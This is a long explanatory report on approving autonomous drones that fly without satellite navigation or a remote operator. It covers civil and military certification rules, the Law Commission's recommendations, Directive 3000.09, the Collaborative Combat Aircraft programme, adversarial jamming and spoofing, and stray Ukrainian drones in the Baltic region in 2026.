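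The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

A proposed requirement would have operators report each drone's flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that take it into an unauthorised area. The FAA could then calculate failure rates instead of relying on totals that companies choose to publish. To assess GPS-denied flight, the agency would also need to know how many of those hours the drone flew without a trustworthy satellite position.

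### Europe's three categories

The European Union sorts drone operations by risk. In the open category, an operator can fly a drone under 25 kilograms within sight and below 120 metres without asking permission. The specific category covers riskier flights, for which the operator normally needs an authorisation supported by a risk assessment such as SORA. The certified category resembles crewed aviation in that the authority certifies the aircraft and the operator, and licenses the remote pilot if there is one. Carrying people always falls into this category.

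Britain inherited the same three categories from EU law. The Law Commission explains that autonomous operations are allowed only in the specific and certified categories. A 2-kilogram drone on a pre-programmed flight over an empty field therefore needs an authorisation if nobody can intervene, however low the risk.

The corridor drone's operator would most likely apply in the specific category. The authority would authorise that operator to fly in stated conditions, so permission to fly over farmland would not extend to the next town. This suits a safety case with a narrow operational design domain. An applicant also can't rely on another operator's authorisation alone, because the aircraft, the ground below and the interference may all differ.

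Applicants who rely on a learned component face a further difficulty in Europe, because EASA's proposed detailed AI specifications do not yet cover Level 3 systems.

### The British route and the Law Commission's recommendations

In April 2025 Britain's CAA introduced its own version of SORA, which made it easier to apply in the specific category. The certified category is much less developed. Britain has no certification specifications written for drones, so the Law Commission concludes that a drone's initial airworthiness cannot be certified. New international standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026, but they cover remotely piloted aircraft and do not address autonomous ones.

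The Law Commission published its final report on aviation autonomy on 20 May 2026. Of its 38 recommendations, 15 concern passenger aircraft with a remote pilot, and only three set requirements specifically for autonomous flights. The most important of the three would change who, or what, has to meet the pilot's duties.

At present, an operator with no remote pilot has to allocate the pilot's duties to somebody else. The Commission considers this unworkable, since nobody can carry them out during the flight. It would instead require the operator to use an aircraft that can:

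- keep to the limits and conditions in its authorisation
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and end the flight if continuing may endanger others
- obey the restrictions in designated zones
- follow the operator's procedures
- stay away from emergency services at work unless it has their permission.

This change is sensible because it makes the aircraft's design responsible for tasks that only the aircraft can perform. But three of the five duties are hard to meet without satellite navigation or a link. Obeying zone restrictions, for instance, depends on a correct position. No one can demonstrate that an aircraft avoids "any" risk of collision, so the CAA would have to turn that duty into a target rate, such as the one in 10 million hours used earlier.

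The duty to avoid emergency services is harder to meet when the drone has no link to its operator. If a fire breaks out beside the route ten minutes after take-off and a police helicopter arrives, an operator with a working link could reroute the drone. Without a link, either the drone has to recognise the emergency with its own sensors, or the operator has to keep flights so short, or routes so remote, that the situation is unlikely to arise. The safety case has to include whichever of these the operator chooses.

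The other two recommendations would make flight data recorders mandatory on autonomous drones and on autonomous passenger aircraft that take off vertically. Missing flight data hampered both the Alauda and Ingenuity investigations. On a GPS-denied drone, the recorder would have to store raw satellite, camera and inertial data as well as the computed position. Investigators would need the raw data to reconstruct what happened after a smooth spoofing attack, because the computed position would show a normal flight down the middle of the corridor.

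### Where the Commission declined to recommend changes

The Commission declined to extend the open category to autonomous flights. It expects approval in the specific category to become quicker and wants the CAA to learn from flights in that category first, so even very low-risk unsupervised flights will need individual permission for some time. The CAA has a simpler approach for places where other aircraft are unlikely, such as close to tall structures, but has yet to decide whether it will cover autonomous operations.

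The Commission also made no formal recommendation on who should take over a pilot's duties when an autonomous aircraft carries passengers. It considered three options: the operator, the cabin and ground crew, or a new kind of flight supervisor who could check the aircraft beforehand but not intervene in flight. It broadly preferred the operator, because one party would then be responsible for the safety of the whole flight. The operator could still delegate practical tasks.

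The Commission considers the existing certification framework good enough for simpler uses of AI. More advanced AI may need a different one, but the Commission does not expect approvals for at least a decade, so it considers specific recommendations premature. A decade is a long time to forecast in this field, and if developers apply sooner, the CAA will have to handle their applications under a framework that the Commission thinks may need revisiting.

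The rules of the air, which govern how aircraft give way and keep apart, also pose an unresolved problem, because many of them depend on a pilot's judgement or on spoken instructions from controllers. The Commission recommends a forum of regulators, companies and other airspace users to work out how these rules should apply to autonomous aircraft, but the forum could not change the law. The government was due to give an interim response to the report within six months of publication and a full response within a year.

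### Who pays after an accident

The law on accidents is better prepared for autonomous aircraft than the law on approval. Aviation already has strict liability, which applies even when the liable party did nothing wrong. Airlines are liable for passengers' injuries and deaths, and aircraft owners or long-term lessees are liable for damage on the ground. The Commission expects both regimes to keep working without a pilot.

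If the corridor drone accepted a false position and crashed into a house, the householder would therefore not have to prove whether the map, the neural network or the spoofer caused the crash. The drone's owner would pay first and might then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the law on that second claim is less certain. The claim could be for negligence or for a defective product, and the Commission considers that both areas of law need a wider review because of AI. It started a separate project on product liability in 2025.

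Insurance is another difficulty for flights under jamming. The Commission wants the government's review of drone insurance to consider the risk of the operation, access to incident data and war risk. If a state's military jams satellite signals and causes a civilian drone to crash, an insurer might treat the loss as an act of war and refuse to pay. An operator near a conflict should agree with its insurer before the first flight on whether the policy covers such a loss.

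The Commission would also update the criminal law on interference. Hijacking in Britain currently requires the offender to be on board, which doesn't suit a drone that carries no people. The proposed offence would include seizing control remotely by technical means, so it could cover a spoofer who deliberately steers a drone off its route. A related offence would explicitly cover intentional interference with signals that an aircraft needs for navigation. These changes may help punish an attacker, but an assessor can't count them as a technical barrier.

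### Whether any approval covers both conditions

None of these approvals or proposed rules covers a planned flight with neither satellite navigation nor anyone able to intervene. An authority may still have permitted such a flight, since authorisations in the specific category go to individual operators and often get no publicity. An authorisation for a remote test range would be a weak precedent for flying over people.

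Civil drones do fly without GPS or an operator indoors and underground. EU guidance exempts flights inside a building from the drone rules when the drone is very unlikely to escape, and the same reasoning can apply to a mine or a closed tunnel. A drone can map a mine with no satellite signal and no link to an operator, even if no aviation authority has ever assessed its navigation. Its flight hours may be good evidence about the software, but they do not count as approval to fly outdoors.

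If a drone's lost-link procedure needs GPS and its lost-GPS procedure needs a pilot, an applicant cannot combine the existing approvals for those two procedures to cover losing both GPS and the control link.

Even the largest delivery fleet may have little experience of losing GPS and the operator link at once. Suppose GPS interference affects one flight hour in 1,000 and the link is down for one hour in 1,000, independently of each other. Both would then be lost together in one hour in a million, or less than two hours in Zipline's estimated 1.7 million flight hours. The real figure could be higher, because a jammer may well block both, but a sensible delivery company also avoids places where it expects jamming.

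An authority could instead approve flight without GPS or an operator directly, starting with short flights over empty land. The applicant would need to show that the drone can detect a false position and land without help, and that something independent of its position estimate, such as a timer, stops it from reaching the nearest town. Existing approvals would still help with the motors, batteries and maintenance, but the applicant would need new evidence for navigation and for flying without intervention.

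## Getting military approval

Armed forces mostly certify their own aircraft. The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind civil aviation rules, excludes military aircraft, so civil regulators have no authority over their design. In the United States, each service certifies the aircraft it flies. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence, sets the rules for all three services.

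A service that certifies its own aircraft has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to use them. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and that nobody in the chain of approval had challenged this.

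### One drone, from design to service

Suppose the US Navy wants the corridor drone to carry medical supplies between bases under jamming, with nobody able to intervene. The Navy later considers arming the drone.

| Step | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness finding | Is the design safe to fly? | The Navy's airworthiness engineers |
| Flight clearance | Which version may fly, and within what limits? | The same engineering organisation |
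| Operational test | Does it work for ordinary crews in realistic conditions? | The Navy's test organisation, with a Pentagon office overseeing selected programmes |
| Policy review, only for some armed drones | May the Navy develop and field this weapon? | Three senior Pentagon officials |

Engineers start the airworthiness finding with MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of criteria that the American services share. For each aircraft, they select the criteria that apply and agree with the developer on how to show compliance with each one. For the supply drone, they can drop the criteria for ejection seats and cabin pressure, but they keep those for structure, propulsion, flight control and software. Edition C of the handbook dates from 2014, before most learned image matchers, so the engineers have to work out for themselves what evidence a trained network needs.

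One of NATO's drone standards, STANAG 4671, covers fixed-wing drones weighing 150 to 20,000 kilograms. Its original scope excluded avoiding other aircraft, deliberate interference with the control link, and flight that the crew cannot predict. An unsupervised drone under jamming needs evidence on at least the first of these, and probably all three. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still have to write most of the argument that the drone's navigation is safe.

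Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, deals more directly with the absence of an operator. It sorts software by how much control it has over a hazard. Software is in the top category if nothing else can detect the hazard and intervene in time, and in the second if an independent safety mechanism has time to act. If a failure could kill someone, both categories require the most rigorous work, so adding a single monitor doesn't reduce the work on the navigation software. That work includes analysis of the design and code, but code analysis reveals little about a trained network.

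The flight clearance sets limits based on the airworthiness evidence. It could restrict the supply drone to one software version, winds of up to 10 metres per second and the routes whose maps the developer has checked. A new matcher would need a new or amended clearance.

### Lighter rules for small and cheap drones

STANAG 4703, NATO's standard for fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kilograms, sets a looser safety target for lighter drones. Above 15 kilograms, the permitted rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour is 0.0015 divided by the drone's weight in kilograms. Below that weight, the rate is fixed.

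| Weight | Permitted catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| 150 kg | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 50 kg | 1 in about 33,000 hours |
| 15 kg or less | 1 in 10,000 hours |

A lighter drone generally does less damage when it falls, so some relaxation is reasonable. But the formula has no term for the number of people below. In the earlier example, the same drone was 50 times as likely to hit somebody in the town as in the corridor.

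Britain's Military Aviation Authority sorts drones into open, specific and certified categories, much as civil rules do, and requires the least from small drones flown in low-risk conditions. In July 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat drones of up to 55 pounds as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and gave commanders more freedom to buy them.

This makes sense for a drone that flies once, over a front line where commanders already accept heavy risks, but less sense for training at home. A unit that flies 1,000 cheap drones for ten hours each accumulates 10,000 flight hours, enough to expect one catastrophic failure at the rate allowed for the lightest class. An assessor should therefore base the target on where the drones fly and how many the unit has, not on their price.

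### Engineers clear the aircraft, commanders trust the pilot

A naval flight clearance assumes that a qualified pilot will fly the aircraft. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, explains that the Navy approves the aircraft and the pilot through very different processes. Engineers analyse the aircraft's risks and certify that a qualified pilot can use it safely. A commanding officer then designates the pilot, largely because the officer trusts the pilot's decisions when something abnormal happens.

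The Navy trusts a helicopter aircraft commander to make decisions in flight after a training syllabus and an oral examination by a board. Engineers don't have to establish how the helicopter will respond if somebody parks a vehicle in the landing zone, because the pilot will decide. If the Navy removes the pilot, the engineers have still certified only the aircraft, and no commanding officer has assessed the system that now makes the decisions. Costello concludes that no method existed for certifying an aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

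He proposes one, using a helicopter landing in a confined area as the example:

1. Break the pilot's decision into basic requirements, such as whether the wind and the elevation of the landing zone are within limits.
2. Write a specification of the conditions in which the software may decide for itself.
3. Use mathematical proof to check the specification.
4. Give the software developers a protocol that keeps the vehicle within those conditions.

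The protocol has eight assessments with two possible results each, which gives 2⁸, or 256, combinations. An assessor can list them all and check that the protocol gives an acceptable decision in every case. This check does not cover any factors that the eight assessments leave out.

Costello analysed flight-test data from an autonomous system that chose landing sites and landed a UH-1 helicopter. The system could complete the task in controlled conditions, but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. These results come from one system and one task, and newer software may well cope with more, but a better success rate would not settle who certifies the software's decisions.

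A pilot needs an adequate picture of the surroundings to make sound decisions, but adequacy is hard to test. Costello ran 729 simulations with different combinations of radar and infrared sensor errors, and measured how far the combined position estimate was from the true position. This replaces a subjective judgement with a distance in metres. The supply drone has a similar test, which compares the protection level with the alert limit.

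Long observation of flights gives a commander less reason to trust software than to trust a pilot, because an update can change a drone's decisions overnight, while a qualified pilot keeps their judgement from one month to the next. One mistaken designation would also affect every drone with the same software.

### When Directive 3000.09 applies

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navigating without an operator therefore does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon system.

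| System | Senior policy review? |
|---|---|
| Unarmed supply drone that nobody can redirect | No, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Armed drone sent to a particular target that an operator selected | No, because it counts as semi-autonomous |
| Armed drone that selects its own ground targets | Yes |
| Supervised system that defends a crewed base against incoming missiles | No, because the directive exempts it |

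A drone could therefore fly for three hours to a bridge that an operator chose before launch, without GPS or a radio link, and the Navy would not need the senior review. If the map matcher confused two similar bridges, the drone would attack the wrong one. The directive's testing rules still apply to this drone because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. They don't cover the supply drone, which falls under the airworthiness process and the Navy's ordinary test rules.

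### What the directive requires of testing

Weapons under the directive must go through "rigorous" verification and realistic testing, whichever Pentagon purchasing route the programme takes. The tests must show that the system works as expected against opponents who adapt, and include an analysis of unexpected behaviour. The directive counts jamming, spoofing and lost communications among the causes of failure, so if spoofing moves a drone off course, the developer can't set that flight aside as enemy action.

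The system also has to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. On an unsupervised flight no operator can give that input, so the system must stop. A timer can enforce the time limit, but a false position can defeat the area limit, as it did the geofence in the earlier example.

The directive sets no failure rate. It makes a Pentagon under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It sets no target for crashes in which a drone loses its position and hits a house without using its weapon, so the airworthiness finding has to cover them.

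After the first operational tests, the developer has to check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. The directive describes this check in terms of operating states and the transitions allowed between them. For example, an armed drone with four states (navigating by satellite, navigating by map, holding and landing) has up to 12 transitions. An update that adds a fifth state, for flying on visual-inertial odometry (VIO) alone, adds up to eight more. The new state needs its own tests, and the new transitions may require the Navy to repeat operational tests of the whole system.

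This rule is sensible because failures often occur when software switches modes. It would help less with an update like the one to Amazon's MK30 delivery drones, which apparently added no new state but made the software misjudge when to enter an existing one. The general check on safety features would have to catch that error.

The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram the AI quickly with new data. Quick retraining is useful when an opponent changes tactics, but each retrained network needs new evidence. If retraining takes two days and the tests take two months, a commander will be under pressure to fly the new version before the tests are finished.

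### The senior review and its waiver

An autonomous weapon that needs the review goes through it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At that stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that tests have covered realistic conditions and that somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

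A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, intended environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, if the Navy moved a drone approved for desert flights with light jamming to a snowy coast with heavy spoofing, it could not rely on the earlier approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so the Navy would still have to decide what it means.

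The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the senior approvals but not the testing requirements, which are in a separate part of the directive. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

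Little public information exists about the review, so applicants have few ways to learn what evidence has satisfied officials before. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Before planning tests around the 2023 version, an applicant in December 2026 has to check whether a newer one has replaced it.

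A Senate committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the existing review into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help future assessors.

The same draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to stop them, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. An armed drone with no communications link could not easily comply. Its developer would have to argue that supervision before launch is enough, or such flights would need an exception. This is a committee draft, and the final act may differ.

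### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The policy covers the ministry's use of AI with or without weapons, so it would apply to the supply drone's image matcher even though the American directive excludes the drone. It applies to an AI system from planning through development and testing to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for implementing it.

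JSP 936 supplements the MAA's airworthiness rules, so a British team would need one argument for the matcher under JSP 936 and another for the whole aircraft under the MAA's rules. Both arguments should use the same operational design domain. If the matcher's argument relies on maps being less than two years old but the aircraft's clearance doesn't limit map age, the drone could legally fly with older maps that the evidence doesn't cover. JSP 936 doesn't set a target failure rate for navigation, so the team has to take one from the airworthiness rules.

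### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The largest current test of the American military approval process is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an Air Force programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. For the programme, General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A.

Each aircraft has two main layers of software, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* calls flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy includes the autopilot and handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy is an "AI pilot" that turns simple directions from a human into manoeuvres, and other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, are developing it.

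On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash and attributed it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

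An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight to calculate how fast it must fly, because the wing's lift grows with the square of the speed. If the weight it uses is 20 per cent too low, the speed it calculates will be about 11 per cent too low. It needs the centre of gravity because a tail-heavy aircraft responds more sharply to the same control movement. The published explanation doesn't cover how large the error was or how the wrong value got into the calculation. An assessor would need both facts to judge whether the new software removes the cause or only corrects one value.

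The fault was in the autopilot, not the AI pilot. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces it to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. This is a concern for run-time assurance, which often relies on the conventional flight software as the trusted fallback. If the monitor had disconnected a misbehaving AI pilot on that flight, it would have given control to the autopilot that was about to fail.

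The Anduril aircraft kept flying during the pause. In April, airmen from an experimental operations unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew it on multiple sorties from Edwards Air Force Base. These sorties are useful evidence about whether an ordinary unit can operate the aircraft. The magazine's account does not give the number of hours flown under the AI pilot or mention any flight without GPS.

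Both companies have since received production contracts, Scanlon (2026) reported on 18 June in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. A missile launch shows that the aircraft can release a weapon safely, but it provides little evidence about navigation.

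### Contracts that leave out navigation

In the Belfer Center paper *Navigating Without GPS*, Catherine Mignone argues that the CCA's autonomy contracts specify what the autonomy should do, but not how the aircraft should navigate without GPS or how it should perform when navigation fails. This leaves each programme to make its own assumptions. She wants the Pentagon to require a complete system of backup methods with documented failure modes, whereas it now tends to ask for particular sensors.

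Armed forces often keep the navigation performance of combat aircraft secret, so a requirement may exist even if none has been published. Her recommendation is sound either way, because a sensor that fails over snow can still fulfil a contract that asks for "a vision-based navigation sensor". A testable requirement for the supply drone might instead specify that the position error must stay below 10 metres over the stated terrain for 60 minutes without satellites. The software would have to give a warning within 2 seconds when it can't guarantee this, and the drone would then have to reach a listed landing site.

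The paper's own demonstration is weaker support. Mignone built a browser simulation in which a drone tries image matching first, then terrain matching, then magnetic navigation, and otherwise relies on inertial sensors. In one run over Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under complete cloud, it attempted fixes at 44 checkpoints:

| Method | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Image matching | 0 |
| Terrain matching | 31 |
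| Magnetic navigation | 10 |
| No fix, inertial sensors only | 3 |

The 93 per cent success rate mostly reflects numbers built into the simulation. The simulation gives terrain matching about a 78 per cent chance of success at each checkpoint, which would produce 34 fixes out of 44, and magnetic navigation about 88 per cent, which would produce 11 or 12 of the remaining 13. A low atoll surrounded by sea is also a poor place to match terrain, as the paper's description of the method implies. The simulation leaves out spoofing, and Mignone acknowledges that it doesn't validate any hardware. It illustrates how a drone can switch between methods, but an assessor can't use its error figures.

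### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The office approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would save more than $300 million a year.

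The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. In the 2027 request, the Air Force also asked for about $1.4 billion to develop the CCA and nearly $1 billion to buy it, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*.

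Supporters of faster fielding can point to a June 2025 Government Accountability Office report, which found that major weapon programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. Navigation software that can handle today's jamming could be useless by then. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the CCA for the Air Force, defends the programme as accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk". If a fault crashes an uncrewed prototype in the desert, the Air Force loses money, but in wartime the same fault could lead to the loss of a crewed fighter that depends on the drone.

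Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter of 12 June 2026 that a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what would protect them if the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Earlier audit evidence weakens the claim that independent testers cause the delays. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the test office had few serious disputes with programmes and that its oversight had added little to their cost or schedule.

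Helfrich's argument is a good reason to fly prototypes early, but not to have fewer people examine the results, because accepting risk in testing reduces risk in operations only if the tests find the faults. The production contracts came four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. Even if the aircraft had flown five hours a day during those weeks without another loss, the 140 hours could not support a claim that the loss rate was lower than about one per 47 flight hours. A production contract doesn't permit combat use, so the Air Force still has time to collect more flight hours, but it will be buying aircraft while it does.

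Losing independent testers matters more for an unsupervised drone than for most weapons. Costello's tests found the system's weakness in situations nobody had planned for, and a developer's own team is the least likely to think of those. A service with fewer central testers could hire an outside laboratory or have a different service choose the test routes and conditions, as the organisers did in the SPRIN-D contest. The outside laboratory or service needs the authority to publish a failure, or at least to report it to the official who signs the clearance.

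## What changes when an opponent is interfering

An opponent in a war can jam a drone, collect the wreckage, work out how the drone responded and try something else the next night, whereas a laboratory's jamming ends with the test. This weakens much of the evidence in a safety case, because that evidence assumes future flights will resemble past ones.

### Failures that somebody causes on purpose

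The zero-failure rule assumes a constant failure rate. If a supply drone flies on 50 nights under jamming without a failure, the rule supports a claim that the drone fails on fewer than 6 per cent of nights. But if the opponent finds a trick that works on the 51st night and repeats it, the failure rate could rise to nearly 100 per cent. The first 50 nights were good evidence about the tricks the opponent had tried by then.

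An opponent can also make a rare condition common. In the earlier test example, the drone met a slow spoof once in 1,000 hours of flight and strayed in one of every 100 encounters. If an opponent transmits that spoof during every hour of flight, the same drone strays once in 100 hours, which is 1,000 times its target rate.

Averages over many kinds of attack are misleading for the same reason. Suppose a drone withstands nine kinds of attack 99.9 per cent of the time and a tenth kind only half the time. Its average is about 95 per cent, but an opponent who discovers the tenth kind will use only that one. The assessor should judge the drone by its result against the kind of attack it handles worst.

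A safety case can separate how often the drone fails under a specified attack from how often such attacks happen. Engineers can measure the failure rate on a test range, for example with a transmitter of a given power at a given distance. Intelligence staff estimate the attack rate, which may change within days. If the opponent builds more transmitters of the same type, only the attack rate needs revising, but a new type of attack requires new tests.

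### Conditions that nobody can list in full

The operational design domain for the corridor drone already included absent or false satellite positions at any time. An opponent can change the other conditions too. Smoke can hide landmarks, a bright light can blind a camera, and shelling can flatten the buildings that a map matcher relies on. A shelled town could be as hard to match as the disaster maps that Gao and colleagues tested. Air defences can also damage a drone without bringing it down, leaving it to fly in an untested state.

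A developer can still test the most likely conditions, but can't claim that the list of conditions is complete. The most dependable claims are those that hold regardless of what the sensors report, such as a limit on how long the drone's fuel can last.

### Lost aircraft, secret results and cheap designs

Suppose 100 drones set out and 60 come back. The recorders on three of the 60 show a navigation fault, a rate of 5 per cent. If none of the 40 missing drones had such a fault, the true rate is 3 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 43 per cent. The recovered recorders can't narrow that range, and drones built for one-way flights bring back no recorders. A radio link could send some data home before a drone is lost, but jamming tends to cut the link when the data would be most useful.

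Armed forces have good reason to keep their results secret, because an opponent who knew the threshold of a drone's consistency test could keep a false signal just within it. But secrecy also stops outside engineers from finding mistakes. A military could let cleared reviewers from another service see the thresholds, and publish only outcomes such as the number of flights, stray drones and injuries.

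Price limits what a designer can add to a drone. Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* describes the type that came down in Finland in March 2026 as simple, mass-produced and made of inexpensive materials. Ukraine uses such decoys to make Russia spend costly missiles. If a decoy costs $3,000 and a second navigation system adds $1,000, a budget of $3 million buys 750 drones instead of 1,000. A commander who expects to lose most of them anyway will usually want the 1,000. But some safeguards add little to the price, such as a timer that ends the flight on a drone that already has a flight computer.

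### Updates that arrive faster than the tests

When an opponent changes its jamming, drone makers change their software, so each version collects few flight hours. If a force launches 1,000 one-way drones every two weeks, each on a six-hour flight, and updates the navigation software just as often, each version flies 6,000 hours at most. Those hours could support a claimed failure rate of about one in 2,000 hours at best.

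One remedy is to update the navigation software often and the safety monitor rarely. A monitor that stayed the same for six months would accumulate 78,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of one in 26,000 hours if nothing went wrong. That record would remain valid after a navigation update only if the update didn't change the monitor's inputs, and the update to the Orca delivery drone did change them.

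Some updates also need less retesting than others. A developer could sort them in advance:

| What changes | Example | Minimum checks before the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| Map data | New images of a shelled town | Compare the map with recent pictures from other flights |
| A setting | A stricter limit for accepting satellite positions | Replay recorded attacks and count false alarms |
| The program or a trained network | A retrained image matcher | Repeat the full test set, then fly over an empty range |
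| The safety monitor | A new way of measuring flight time | Repeat all monitor tests, including every known way of disabling it |

The recorded attacks are especially valuable because the developer can replay them overnight. They don't include attacks the opponent hasn't tried yet, so a sensible force would put a new version on a tenth of its drones first. If the update has a serious fault, a force with 1,000 drones would then lose 100 instead of all of them. Updating in stages takes longer, though, and commanders may not have the time.

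### When a safety rule helps the opponent

Programming a drone to land whenever its position is uncertain protects people outside its corridor. It also gives an opponent an easy way to stop the drone, because making its position uncertain takes less skill than steering it to a false destination. Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify how much of the mission a developer should give up to keep the drone from leaving its corridor.

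Suppose the supply drone makes 100 flights and jamming makes its position doubtful on 80 of them. If it lands at once each time, only 20 deliveries arrive. Suppose each emergency landing has a one in 1,000 chance of hurting somebody, while each stray has a one in 50 chance because it can end in a town. The result depends on how well the drone navigates while its position is in doubt:

| Rule | Deliveries | Emergency landings | Strays | Expected number of flights that hurt somebody |
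|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land at once | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Continue; 10% of doubtful flights stray | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Continue; 5% stray | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Continue; 1% stray | About 99 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

In this example, landing at once is safer only if more than 5 per cent of the doubtful flights would stray. Below that, continuing is better for the mission and for bystanders, because 80 unplanned landings are also risky. A developer who wants the drone to continue therefore needs evidence of how often it strays under jamming, which is hard to get.

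The calculation also assumes that the landings happen at random places. An opponent can put the jammer beside a crowded market, so that each drone comes down there. Each design option moves the risk to somebody else:

| Response to a doubtful position | How an opponent can exploit it | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| End the flight at once | Jam the route, or jam it where a landing does most harm | People under the route, and patients waiting for the supplies |
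| Continue on backup navigation | Mislead the backup as well | People outside the corridor, perhaps in another country |
| Continue for a limited time, then land | Keep jamming until the time runs out | People within the distance the drone can cover in that time |
| Turn towards an area chosen as empty | Find out where it is and wait there | Anyone who is in that area after all |
| Plan routes far from towns and borders | Concentrate air defences on the remaining routes | The force, which loses more drones |

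A commander can reasonably accept risk for soldiers who need the supplies, but villagers across a border haven't accepted it and gain nothing from the flight. The safety case should record the choice and name the official who made it, because otherwise a programmer may make it by setting a threshold.

Separate limits for the mission and for bystanders would reduce the conflict. A position uncertain by 2 kilometres is useless for finding a landing pad but good enough for staying out of a neighbouring country 30 kilometres away. Suppose a long-range drone has lost its satellite position and flies at 150 kilometres per hour using only compass and airspeed. If its heading is wrong by up to 3 degrees and the wind forecast by up to 5 metres per second, it can drift sideways by about 26 kilometres in an hour. It might cross the border after about 70 minutes, so by then it needs a map fix or has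 to come down.

This only works if the border check ignores the satellite receiver, because a successful spoof raises no doubt about the position.

### The drones that strayed in 2026

Ust-Luga, a Russian oil port on the Gulf of Finland, is about 30 kilometres from Estonia, according to ERR News' *Air threat alert*. In 2026, Ukraine attacked Ust-Luga and other nearby ports with long-range drones, some of which ended up in Finland and the Baltic states. This had rarely happened before. The first Ukrainian drone entered Estonia in August 2025, according to OSW's *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026).

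According to Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days by early December, and six had fallen in the country (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Most of the 39 stayed for only minutes. Over the same period, Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia.

Ukrainian drones began straying into Baltic airspace in late March. On 23 March, one came down in Lithuania about 30 kilometres from Belarus, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Lithuanian radar had not detected it. Two days later, one crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Two more fell in or near Estonia's eastern border region on 31 March, one of them into Lake Peipus.

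Finland found three drones in March and a fourth in April. Kurs' *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* reports that all four carried explosives and that one probably blew up in mid-air. The authorities destroyed the other three in controlled detonations. *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (Inayatullah, 2026) reports that the drone near Kouvola still had an unexploded warhead when police reached it.

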